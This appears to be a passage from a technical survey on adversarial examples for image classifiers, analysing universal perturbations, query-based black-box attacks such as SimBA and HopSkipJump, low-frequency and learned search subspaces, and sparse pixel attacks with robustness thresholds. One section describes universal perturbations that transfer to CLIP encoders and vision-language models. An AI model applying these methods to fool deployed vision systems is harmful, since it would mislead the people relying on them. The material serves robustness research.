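An attack of this kind can succeed even along a direction that has zero alignment with the gradient. With the earlier score 1 + x₂ − x₁², moving either way along the first axis from the origin reaches the boundary, although the gradient at the origin has no component along that axis. The gradient matrix might therefore not reveal this direction.

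Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for directions in which the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 LeNet curves near many images. They averaged the boundary's curvature matrices near 100 training images and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random vectors from the span of these eigenvectors changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of validation images, and were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of normals did worse. This is better evidence for the role of curvature than the gap in the flat theorem, because both subspaces get the same treatment.

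Shared curvature would also explain why retraining on universal perturbations helped so little. In the 2016 paper, five extra rounds of training on images with such perturbations reduced the success rate of a newly computed vector on VGG-F from 94% to 76%, but repeating the procedure raised it to 80%. If a subspace of vectors works, a network that resists ten of them can remain vulnerable to others. The 2016 algorithm found many different vectors for the same network, with cosines of at most 0.1 between them.

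Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature analysis requires a subspace aligned with the normals at practically all inputs. That is true of the flat theorem, but the curved theorem has no assumption about the normals. They also object that the analysis's conditions refer to the nearest boundary point of each input and are hard to verify in practice. This objection is sound, and the 2017 experiment does not resolve it. The theorem requires curvature of at least κ in every direction of each plane, including along r(x), and a quadratic boundary out to the distance ρ. The experiment measured only the average curvature over directions in the subspace at single boundary points, and this average can be positive even if the boundary bends away in many of those directions. Dohmatob and colleagues don't verify their own smoothness constants for fully trained networks either.

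### Regions that a random shift can leave

The two theorems on compact regions need no information about gradients or curvature. They appear in the 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues but not in the published version, although the published version's conclusion still mentions the result.

Theorem 6 assumes that the positive region is a ball of radius 1 and that the data fill it uniformly. Adding any fixed vector of length ε, in any direction, then moves at least a share

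$$1-e^{-d\varepsilon^2/8}$$

of the inputs out of the ball. For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, this is 98.0%.

The inputs that stay inside lie in the overlap between the ball and a copy of it shifted by ε. This overlap fits into a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so its share of the volume is at most (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−dε²/8). In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A random shift is nearly parallel to the surface for most inputs, but it still moves them outside the ball because the surface curves away.

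For large d, the true share is close to 2Φ(ε√d/2) − 1, which is 99.5% in the example. The preprint also gives a sharper lower bound for ε between √(8/d) and 2, but it comes to 99.64% here, which is more than the true share, so the bound is wrong. The proof covers only one of the two caps that make up the lens. Doubling the subtracted term corrects the bound to 99.3%.

A vector exactly √d times shorter than a typical input has a true success rate of 38%, and the theorem guarantees 12%, although the preprint's summary gives a rate close to 100%. Reaching 99% takes a vector about five times as long, which is still small compared with the input when d is large.

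Theorem 7 extends the result to any compact region with uniform data. By a rearrangement inequality, the average overlap between a region and its randomly shifted copies is largest, for a given volume, when the region is a ball, so some vector of length at most ε must do at least as well as the corresponding average for the ball. The theorem as printed replaces ε in the bounds of Theorem 6 with ε/(2R), where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. For the unit ball, this lowers the guarantee from 98% to 62%. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, since the proof supports ε/R with a negligible correction. The preprint also gives a radius for the cube that is twice the correct value, which is about 6.8 for the unit cube with d = 784.

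Both theorems have unrealistic premises, since real images do not fill a decision region uniformly. If the density of the data is at most U times the uniform density, the proof of Theorem 6 limits the share of the data that stays inside the region to U·exp(−dε²/8). Like the similar correction in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, this fails when images occupy a tiny part of the region. For example, if all the data lie within half a radius of the centre, no vector shorter than half a radius moves any of them out.

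The preprint conjectures that a density bounded away from zero would be enough. This is true in a weak sense, because a density of at least half the uniform one guarantees half the original rate, but no more. For example, if half of the data fill the ball uniformly and the other half are at its centre, the rate falls from 98% to 49%.

The theorem also counts an attack as successful when it only pushes a point outside the set of valid images. If the positive region is the whole cube of possible images, with 784 independent pixel values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then adding 0.005 to every pixel (about 1.3 grey levels) pushes at least one pixel above the maximum in 98% of images. The network has not confused one class with another in these cases, and clipping the pixels back into range would return the images to the positive region. To cause a misclassification, the vector has to lead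 to a valid image that the network assigns to another class, and compactness does not guarantee this. The theorem also cannot cover both classes of a two-class problem, because the complement of a compact region is never compact.

Measurements on trained networks also contradict the prediction that a random direction is enough. If the images of a class filled a ball whose radius is the length of a typical ImageNet image, a random vector with 4% of that length would move almost all of them out of it. On CaffeNet, such a vector changed only 10% of the labels. Sutton and colleagues took each ImageNet image that they could attack successfully and tried 2,000 random perturbations, each up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found. On ResNet-50, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5% of these images. The universal vectors that work on trained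 networks evidently depend on specific directions, which the compact-region theorems do not describe.

### Universal vectors for fully trained networks

One theorem derives universal perturbation directions for trained networks. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained by gradient flow on clustered data. Each cluster has one label and a centre of length √d, and different centres are nearly orthogonal. If the training loss becomes small enough, the network converges in direction to one that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation much shorter than √d can change its predicted label on a typical test input. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works across inputs and across separately trained networks. Robust networks also exist for the same data, and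 fooling them requires a perturbation of order √d.

A linear score illustrates where the weakness comes from. Suppose there are n orthogonal centres μ_j with labels y_j = ±1. The score

$$f(x)=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x$$

equals y_j at the centre of cluster j, so it classifies every centre correctly. Its gradient has length √(n/d), which puts each centre at a distance of only √(d/n) from the boundary. With d = 150,528 and n = 300, this distance is about 22. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would allow perturbations of up to about 274. The linear score adds up evidence from all 300 clusters, and an attacker can shift all of it a little at once by moving along the gradient. The direction is the same for every input, although the sign has to match the class.

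The theorem's conditions are strict for small images. They allow at most two clusters for d = 784, but about 300 for d = 150,528, when the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise has standard deviation 1/√d in each coordinate. Real classes are also unlikely to form such regular clusters.

The result also depends on the architecture. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that gradient flow then leads to an accurate and robust network. Clustered data and gradient-based training therefore do not guarantee that universal perturbations exist.

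### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer algorithms show how much the 2016 method could miss. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports the following shares of changed labels for vectors computed on AlexNet and then tested on five networks:

| Network tested | 2016 algorithm | 2025 algorithm | 2016 algorithm, 500 images | 2025 algorithm, 500 images |
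|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 84% | 97% | 49% | 96% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% | 54% | 18% | 48% |
| VGG-16 | 39% | 68% | 23% | 63% |
| VGG-19 | 37% | 63% | 23% | 58% |
| ResNet-152 | 22% | 39% | 14% | 34% |

Anyone who tested AlexNet with the older algorithm and 500 images would have concluded that half of them were safe. The figures for the other four networks are lower because the attacker computed the vector without using those networks. But all five networks date from 2015 or earlier.

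Much of the recent work targets models that connect images and text, such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested universal perturbations on nine CLIP image encoders that the attacker could not inspect, and on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Success on unfamiliar models depended mainly on which encoders the attacker had used to compute the perturbation, not on the images. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that perturbations carried over less well to new datasets than to new models. The two results differ on how much the data matter, but both show perturbations carrying over between models, so the useful directions are not specific to one set of trained weights.

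The analysis of fixed vectors covers only part of the perturbation in some of these attacks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed image perturbation with a fixed replacement word in the text. Replacing a word is a discrete change, so it has no small Euclidean length to compare with a margin.

Success is also harder to define when a model writes a free-form answer. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared 6,615 pairs of responses from four open vision-language models, with and without a universal perturbation. The perturbation altered the response in 66.4% of pairs, but a language model acting as judge rated the change as substantial or complete in only 46.6%. Neither figure is a fooling rate as the theorems define it, because an answer can change without crossing a boundary between two classes. The test used only seven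 photographs, a small sample for a claim about every image.

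## Black-box attacks that search few directions

An attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs has to estimate the gradient from queries. Depending on the service, the output may be a confidence for each class or only the winning label. Dohmatob and colleagues motivate their theory with the success of these black-box attacks, arguing that if few queries are enough, adversarial perturbations must be common in low-dimensional subspaces. But the number of queries, the dimension of the subspace and the number of changed coordinates are different quantities, and the theorems concern only the dimension.

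### Estimating a direction from labels

Suppose the attacker knows a point on the decision boundary, perhaps found by bisecting the line between the original image and an image of another class. They take B short random steps from this point within a subspace V and query the label after each. They add up the steps that landed on one side of the boundary and subtract the others. The result points roughly along the gradient's projection onto V. HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack, repeats this procedure at successive boundary points.

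Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, calculated the accuracy of this estimate. Let the steps be orthogonal unit vectors, scaled down until the boundary looks flat, and let α be the alignment of V. A random unit vector in V has an average absolute component of c_k·α/√k along the gradient, where c_k is about 0.8 for large k. The signs make all B contributions add up, while the sum of the vectors has length √B. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore

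$$c_k\,\alpha\,\sqrt{B/k}\qquad\text{for } B\le k .$$

On a flat boundary, the required budget is the margin divided by this cosine. Squaring gives a relation between queries and budget that is not in the paper:

$$B\,\varepsilon^2\;\approx\;\frac{\pi}{2}\,m_f(x)^2\,\frac{k}{\alpha^2}.$$

If the attacker makes one query per dimension of a random k-dimensional subspace, the number of queries grows with k and the budget falls as 1/√k, because α is near √(k/d). For a colour photograph with d = 150,528 and a margin of 0.2, an attack with k = 1,505 needs 1,505 queries and a budget of about 2.5. Using ten times as many dimensions and queries lowers the budget to 0.8.

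However, choosing a random subspace in advance doesn't save any queries, because α² is then k/d and the right-hand side no longer depends on k. An attacker who makes 1,505 queries in the whole space also needs a budget of 2.5, since 1,505 random directions span a random subspace of that dimension. A subspace helps only if it contains a larger share of the gradient than of the dimensions. The ratio of these shares, α²d/k, measures how concentrated the gradient is in the subspace. With a concentration of 4, the attacker needs a quarter of the queries at the same budget, or half the budget for the same number of queries.

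Li and colleagues report an alignment α of 0.5 for a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, which is a concentration of 4. With 100 queries, searching only this subspace doubles the expected cosine from 0.02 to 0.04. (The paper gives 0.06, which exceeds its theorem's upper limit of 0.052.) But however many queries the attacker makes, the perturbation can't be smaller than the margin divided by α, which here is twice the margin.

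Averaging many steps is far more efficient than guessing a whole direction and testing it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of random sign vectors an attacker must draw before one has a given cosine with the gradient. For a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, with a 50% chance of success and the theorem's constant set to 1, the bound is about 15 trillion. A normal approximation puts the true number nearer 46 million. Averaging takes about 48 queries by the formula above, once the attacker is at the boundary. Practical sign-search attacks avoid such large numbers by flipping whole blocks of pixels at once, which reduces the dimension they search.

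### What SimBA's 1,665 counts

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, which uses the classifier's confidences and never estimates a gradient. SimBA goes through the coordinates in random order, each coordinate being one colour of one pixel. At each one it tries adding 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the change if the confidence in the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting 0.2, and if that doesn't lower the confidence either, it leaves the coordinate unchanged.

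Dohmatob and colleagues write that SimBA perturbs as few as 1,665 random coordinates and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. In the original table, 1,665 is the average number of *queries*. The table gives these results for 1,000 ImageNet images, mostly on a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Output used | Average queries | Average Euclidean length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
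| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| Bandits-TD | Confidences | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Confidences | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, low frequencies | Confidences | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The boundary attacks reach 100% by design, because they start from a large perturbation that already succeeds and then shrink it.

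The paper doesn't report how many coordinates SimBA changed, but its perturbation lengths give an estimate. Changing T coordinates by 0.2 each produces a perturbation of length 0.2√T, so a perturbation of the average length, 3.98, changes about 400 coordinates, or 0.26% of the total. The 98.6% success rate isn't for a fixed number of coordinates, because the attack could try up to 10,000 on a difficult image.

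The coordinates SimBA tries span a random subspace, because their order doesn't depend on the image or the network. The coordinates it changes do not, because SimBA selects them by their effect on the particular image. If SimBA stops after k tries, its perturbation lies in the span of the k coordinates tried, so its success rate can't exceed the average fooling rate of subspaces spanned by k random coordinates at the same budget. Each try takes one or two queries, so the average number of tries is between about 830 and 1,665, at most 1.1% of the coordinates.

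A linear model predicts the perturbation length well. The 2016 work on universal perturbations implies that a typical ImageNet image is about 0.2 from the boundary, on the same pixel scale. If the weights are normally distributed, each step moves the image closer to the boundary by an average of 0.2 × 0.8/√d. SimBA should then take about 490 steps and 730 queries, and produce a perturbation of length 4.4. The measured length was 3.98, with a median of 944 queries. By the √(d/k) rule, an attacker who knew the weights but could change only the same 490 coordinates would need a length of about 3.5.

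The agreement is partly luck, because the distance of 0.2 is a rough figure from other networks. Errors in that figure have a limited effect, since the predicted length grows only with its square root. The model also treats the score as linear, which would mean that either adding or subtracting a direction always helps. But in a test on one ImageNet image, only 73% of the single-coordinate directions could lower the confidence, which helps explain why the real attack needed more queries than predicted.

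This model fits label-only attacks much less well. For a flat boundary, the formula from the previous subsection gives about 260 queries for a length of 5.98, but the boundary attack used 123,407. That attack starts far from the original image and takes a random walk, accepting or rejecting each step. Neither the dimension of the search space nor the fooling rate explains most of these queries.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Within 5,000 queries, SimBA removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images, while the low-frequency boundary attack did so for 25%.

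### Low-frequency subspaces

The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. An attacker who uses only the lowest-frequency waves makes smooth changes that stay in a fixed subspace, so the theorems for chosen subspaces apply if their other premises hold. The attacker can choose this subspace without querying the model, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies and networks plausibly respond to that content.

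Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, first measured how restricting the search affects the size of the perturbation, using full access to a ResNet-50. They ran a standard gradient attack and projected its gradient onto subspaces of different sizes. The table shows the perturbations' Euclidean lengths, converted from the paper's mean squared errors, relative to the length of 2.05 for the whole space.

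| Dimension k | Success | Relative length, measured | Relative length for a random subspace, √(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

The ratios in the table imply that 2,352 low-frequency dimensions have an alignment of about 1/1.6, or 0.63, and a concentration of about 26, but both are probably far too high. The unrestricted attack's length of 2.05 is ten times the rough distance of 0.2 used above. If that attack missed much shorter perturbations in the whole space, the ratios in the table are too small. Li and colleagues report an alignment of only 0.5 for a subspace with four times as many dimensions. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the last two rows are also skewed towards easier images.

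The query experiments suggest a smaller advantage. In the linear model, SimBA's perturbation length varies with the inverse fourth root of the concentration, so the drop in length from 3.98 to 3.06 implies a concentration of about 2.9. Under the same model, the number of queries should fall by a factor of 1.7, and the median fell by a factor of 1.6, from 944 to 582.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger report a larger gain for the boundary attack, whose median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128. However, a factor of 2 comes from their version making one query per iteration instead of two, and the number of iterations fell by a factor of only 1.8. In their other test, they used the NES attack, which estimates a gradient from the classifier's confidences, to produce a chosen wrong label. Its median also fell by a factor of 1.8, from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

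They also added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 images. Noise from the low-frequency subspaces fooled the network more often than noise from the whole space, and the most effective subspace had about 1/64 of the dimensions. On a flat boundary, the component of such noise along the gradient grows with the square root of the concentration. If the very lowest frequencies were the most useful per dimension, the smallest subspace should therefore have fooled the network most often, but it did not.

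In the boundary attack, the larger subspaces progressed quickly and then stalled, while smaller ones started more slowly but eventually reached short perturbations. This contradicts the simple trade-off between queries and budget, which predicts that a smaller subspace with a high concentration should progress quickly at first and then stall at a longer perturbation. The best subspace size also varied between images, so Guo, Frank and Weinberger let the attack test several sizes on each image and drop the least successful. PSBA, a later attack described in *BlackboxBench* (2023), also searches for the best scale as it runs.

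### Defended networks

A subspace can never have a higher fooling rate than the whole space at the same budget. So if an attack succeeds more often when restricted to low frequencies, the unrestricted version must have missed perturbations that work. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) found such an improvement on defended ImageNet networks.

One study compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, using the same number of dimensions for each and limiting the change to each pixel. Low frequencies were always the most effective, so the smaller search space alone could not explain their success. With full access to an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one when limited to one step. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack did at least as well, except when it had to produce a chosen wrong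 label.

The difference was larger when the attacker computed the perturbation without access to the complete defence. Sharma and colleagues tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which filter or transform the image before it reaches an adversarially trained network. These steps gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the defended networks were overall about as vulnerable to them as an undefended one. At the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel, the perturbations were visible but didn't change what a person would recognise in the picture.

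On undefended networks, the restriction weakened the attack with full access and didn't help perturbations transfer between networks. This fits the query results, since directions that each carry more of the gradient help an attacker limited to a few hundred queries but not one who already has the whole gradient. On CIFAR-10's small images, the restriction only weakened the attack. Success against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all 3,072 dimensions to 26.5% with 48. Both figures probably include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassified without an attack. If so, the attack fooled it on about 48% and 16% of the images it had classified correctly.

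Adversarial training may itself make networks more vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single waves of fixed norm to images and recorded the errors at each frequency. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy images made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. Gradient attacks also found lower-frequency perturbations for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one.

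A single wave can serve as a universal perturbation. On ImageNet, some waves of length 24 reduced a network's accuracy from about 76% to below 10%. Yin and colleagues add the wave to each colour channel separately, so the total length is about 42, or about five times that of the universal vectors of 2016. Computing those vectors, however, required access to the network. They also point out that ordinary networks are vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so filtering out high frequencies can't make them robust.

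### Subspaces learned from other networks

If different networks have similar gradients, an attacker can learn useful directions from a network they control. One version of the attack by Li and colleagues computes gradients on a reference network and uses principal component analysis to find their main directions. This resembles the eigenvector construction for universal perturbations, except that the gradients come from a network other than the target, so how well they align with the target's gradients has to be measured.

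In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace the principal components with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They train it on gradients from a reference network, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that matter most for that network's decision. The attack then draws short random vectors, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into image-sized search directions.

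The table shows the results for HopSkipJump with one of four weighting methods. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs. An attack counts as successful if its perturbation has Euclidean length at most 2.

| Target | Median length, original | Median length, learned | Success, original | Success, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 61% | 80% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 49% | 69% |
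| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 34% | 80% |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 27% | 41% |
| CUB-200, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2.95 | 0.88 | 26% | 76% |

The first four rows each use 100 images, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the gain on birds is much too large for that. The original attack needed about 10,000 queries to fool the bird network on 34% of images, and the new one needed fewer than 1,000. The perturbation length fell by a factor of 3.2, whose square is about 10, so both results are consistent with a concentration of roughly 10. The advantage was smaller on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, where perturbations were limited to 4/255 per pixel and success rose from 42% to 53% and from 24% to 41%.

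The reference data can be quite different from the target's. When the bird classifier had no ImageNet pre-training, the original attack had a median length of 1.81. Directions learned from photographs of faces reduced it to about 0.75, and those learned from ImageNet to about 0.6.

Liu, Shi and colleagues ran every attack until it had nearly stopped improving. The original attacks ended with longer perturbations than the learned search, even though they can in principle reach every perturbation it reaches. Their perturbations were therefore well above the minimum length, and robustness estimates based on them were too optimistic.

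The paper attributes the improvement to a low-rank structure that it says it proves, but the proof doesn't establish the small subspace, shared by all inputs, that the attack needs. For a network with C classes that is linear near an input, the proof shows that the shortest perturbation lies in the span of C gradients, which can be different for every input. The paper also measures a different kind of rank. It treats each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and finds that a few singular values account for most of the change. Low-rank matrices don't form a subspace, because adding two of them can increase the rank.

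The decoder contains ReLU layers, so its outputs don't form a subspace either, and no fixed V has an alignment that would determine the attack's fooling rate. In a direct comparison on the same reference gradients, principal component analysis with 9,024 components did about as well as the original attack and the autoencoder did much better, which suggests that the lack of a fixed subspace matters. Li and colleagues had found a large benefit from principal components in 2020, so the result may depend on the networks or on how the attacker prepares the gradients.

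Recent attacks use both approaches. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which tries to change a network's top K labels, draws its noise from a fixed low-frequency subspace with 9,408 of 150,528 dimensions. The alignment theorems can apply to its perturbations if they stay in that subspace. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves the label-only search from pixels into a latent space, a compressed representation of images. If the map back to pixels is nonlinear, a straight line in that space becomes a curve of images, and the number of latent dimensions can't simply replace k in √(d/k).

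## Attacks that pick a few coordinates for each input

SimBA changes only a small share of the coordinates, and it tries them in random order. A sparse attacker can instead choose the best k coordinates to change for each input. Papers on sparse attacks use ℓ0 for the number of changed coordinates. Most let each changed coordinate take any valid pixel value, or any value at all.

The allowed perturbations form a union of coordinate subspaces, one for every set of k coordinates. With d = 784 and k = 10, there are about 2 × 10²² such sets. A bound for one fixed subspace understates how often the attacker can succeed, because the attacker can choose a different set for each input. If one set works on half of the inputs and another works on the other half, the attacker can fool the classifier on all of them.

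### The gain from choosing

For a linear score and a Euclidean budget, the best set consists of the k coordinates with the largest absolute weights. The following calculation of the gain does not come from the papers. Suppose the weights are normally distributed, and let t be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in absolute size with probability q. The largest share q of the coordinates then carries a share

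$$q+2t\,\varphi(t)$$

of the squared length of the gradient, where φ is the standard normal density. For q = 1%, t is 2.58 and the share is about 8.5%. Its square root is the alignment, 0.29, compared with 0.10 for a random 1%.

| Share of coordinates changed | Alignment, random set | Alignment, best set | Budget falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
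| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 3.6 |

If the limit applies to each coordinate's change instead, an attack on the best 1% of coordinates needs about 28 times the unrestricted budget, and an attack on a random 1% needs 100 times.

A linear score has the same weights at every input, so the whole gain here comes from knowing the weights, and a set of coordinates fixed in advance would do just as well. At the other extreme, if every input had its own independent normal gradient, any fixed 1% of the coordinates would have a typical alignment of 0.10, and only an attacker who chose new coordinates for each input would reach 0.29.

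If changes can be any size, an attacker can fool a two-class linear classifier on every input by changing one coordinate with a nonzero weight. With ten classes and random weights, the attacker can move an input into a given class by changing any one of about a fifth of the coordinates. The attacker raises a coordinate where that class has the largest weight of the ten, or lowers one where it has the smallest.

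### As many coordinates as classes

ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, but Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that, for a network with c classes, changing c + 1 coordinates should still be enough to move an input into any chosen class. They assume that coordinates can take any real value, that the attacker calculates with perfect precision, and that the weights are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as singular matrices.

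They begin with a simpler classifier, in which 20 hyperplanes cut the input space into about a million cells. Each cell has its own pattern of 20 signs and can have any label. The hyperplanes' weights form a matrix with 20 rows and d columns, one for each input coordinate. If some combination of k columns has the sign pattern of the target cell, the attacker can reach that cell from anywhere by moving the k matching coordinates far enough. A random column has the right pattern with a probability of about one in a million. Combinations of two columns produce 40 patterns, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so a few hundred coordinates should be enough for k = 2. In an experiment with d = 250, pairs of columns reached 35% of the cells, and the share rose quickly for larger d.

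For a ReLU network, let x be the input and y any input with the target label. As a point moves along the straight line from x to y, its c class scores trace a path made of straight pieces. The attacker starts at x and freezes all but c of its coordinates. Near any point, a c by c matrix describes how the scores depend on the free coordinates. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker can calculate how to move these coordinates so that the scores follow the path. Whenever a ReLU switches, the matrix changes and the attacker recalculates. At the end, the altered input has exactly the same scores as y. However many steps this takes, only the same c coordinates change. The argument does not carry over to a limit on the Euclidean size of the change, because the lengths of the steps could add up.

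The path can get stuck where a ReLU switches, because the move computed from the new matrix may lead straight back across the boundary. Using one extra coordinate solves this by giving a line of possible moves, part of which lies on the far side. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out another failure, in which the steps keep shrinking and never reach the end of the path. Their argument therefore explains why such examples should exist but does not prove that they do.

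Their test used a network with one hidden layer and an accuracy of 95.72% on MNIST. They made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, although many runs of the algorithm failed. They found no solution with ten pixels. Fewer than 11 pixels might still be enough to change the label, because the algorithm has to reproduce all ten scores, while a new label only requires one score to exceed the others.

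General position is a stronger assumption than it seems. For example, a two-class score could be the median of the 784 coordinates, which is piecewise linear and can be computed exactly by a ReLU network with suitable weights. If 600 coordinates are positive, changing 11 of them cannot make the median negative. The path argument fails because moving a changed value further from the median has no effect on the score, which makes the local matrices singular. With slightly different weights, that value could have a small effect, but the attacker would then need enormous values to change the class.

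Real pixels have a limited range, and Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more coordinates an attacker must change because of it. For a linear score, the number depends on the margin rather than on the number of classes. Suppose an ImageNet image is 0.2 from the boundary, the rough distance used earlier, the weights are normally distributed, and the attacker can turn each mid-grey pixel fully on or off in each colour. Changing about 22 well-chosen pixels is then enough, compared with about 65 random ones.

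Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, measured how the allowed range of pixel values affects attacks on MNIST. Fooling an undefended network took a median of 13 changed pixels when values stayed within the normal range, but only 1 when they could go up to 100 times that range.

### A threshold that applies to every classifier

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, ask how many coordinates an attacker must change before no classifier can remain accurate. In their main example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and each of the d coordinates is an independent normal variable with variance 1 and mean 1/√d times the label. A single coordinate gives almost no information about the label, but the best classifier adds up all d and has an error of 15.9%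 without an attack. The attacker may replace any k coordinates with any values.

A classifier based on a plain sum fails when the attacker can change just one coordinate (k = 1). The paper gives linear classifiers an error of 50% under attack, but by its own definition the error is 100% for any non-constant linear classifier, because changing a single coordinate can push the score in either direction.

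Delgosha and colleagues therefore use truncation. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. Let M be the largest absolute product before the attack. Any changed product above M must be among the k largest, and any below −M must be among the k smallest, so the classifier discards them. The remaining products are at most M in absolute value, and Delgosha and colleagues prove that their sum differs from the full sum before the attack by at most 8kM. M is small when the evidence is spread over many coordinates. If k is much smaller than √(d/ln d), the error under attack again approaches 15.9% as d grows.

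The truncated sum is piecewise linear, like the median. This contradicts the same paper's statement, citing Shamir and colleagues, that every piecewise-linear classifier fails completely against sparse attacks.

For the other half of the result, the attacker removes all information about the label from the input. Suppose the label is +1. The attacker leaves negative coordinates alone. They keep a positive coordinate with a probability equal to its density under the label −1 divided by its density under +1, and otherwise replace it with a random number between −1 and 1. For the label −1, they do the reverse. Each coordinate of the altered input then has the same distribution under both labels, so every classifier is wrong half of the time. The attacker has to know the label and the distribution of the data, but nothing about the classifier.

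This attack changes about 0.8√d coordinates on average. Delgosha and colleagues allow it up to √d·ln d to leave a margin, so their two results match at √d up to logarithmic factors. The constants are too loose to be useful for small images. For d = 784, their upper bound on the error exceeds 100% even if the attacker changes one coordinate, and their impossibility result applies only if the attacker can change at least 187.

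A sharper calculation, not in the paper, gives the threshold almost exactly. The attacker doesn't have to use a new distribution. It is enough to turn the distribution for each label into the average of the two, which halves the expected number of changes to

$$\sqrt{d/(2\pi)}\;\approx\;0.4\sqrt d .$$

A classifier that predicts the majority sign among the coordinates withstands attacks up to the same point. The correct sign leads by about 0.8√d coordinates on average, and each change reduces the lead by at most 2, so the classifier beats guessing as long as k is below about 0.4√d. For d = 784, this limit is about 11 coordinates. An attacker who can change 20 can carry out the erasing attack in more than 99% of cases, so every classifier then has an error of at least 49%.

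Truncation does worse than voting near the threshold. When an attacker changes five of 784 coordinates, truncation has an error of about 47% and voting about 33%. But voting ignores the size of the values, so its error is 21% even without an attack, while truncation loses almost no accuracy if k is small enough.

These errors are measured against the true label, so they differ from fooling rates. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of one half but a fooling rate of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't give a minimum fooling rate for every classifier, but it does for accurate ones. If a classifier's error is 16% without an attack and at least 49% with one, the attacker can fool it on at least 33% of all inputs, or about 39% of those it classified correctly.

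The threshold is sharp here because every coordinate is equally informative. If one coordinate has mean d^(−1/3) times the label and the others stay near 1/√d, the classifier should ignore the most informative coordinate, because it makes the largest products and so weakens the truncation guarantee. Delgosha and colleagues call this step filtration. In another example, the evidence is divided equally among blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on coordinates. The best possible error then rises gradually with k. When k is about the fourth root of d, it is 24% in the limit of large d. (The formula printed for this example omits a square root and would give 31%.)

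In their sequel, *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022) found the same √d threshold for many other kinds of independent noise. Their classifier truncates the sum of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each coordinate favours one label.

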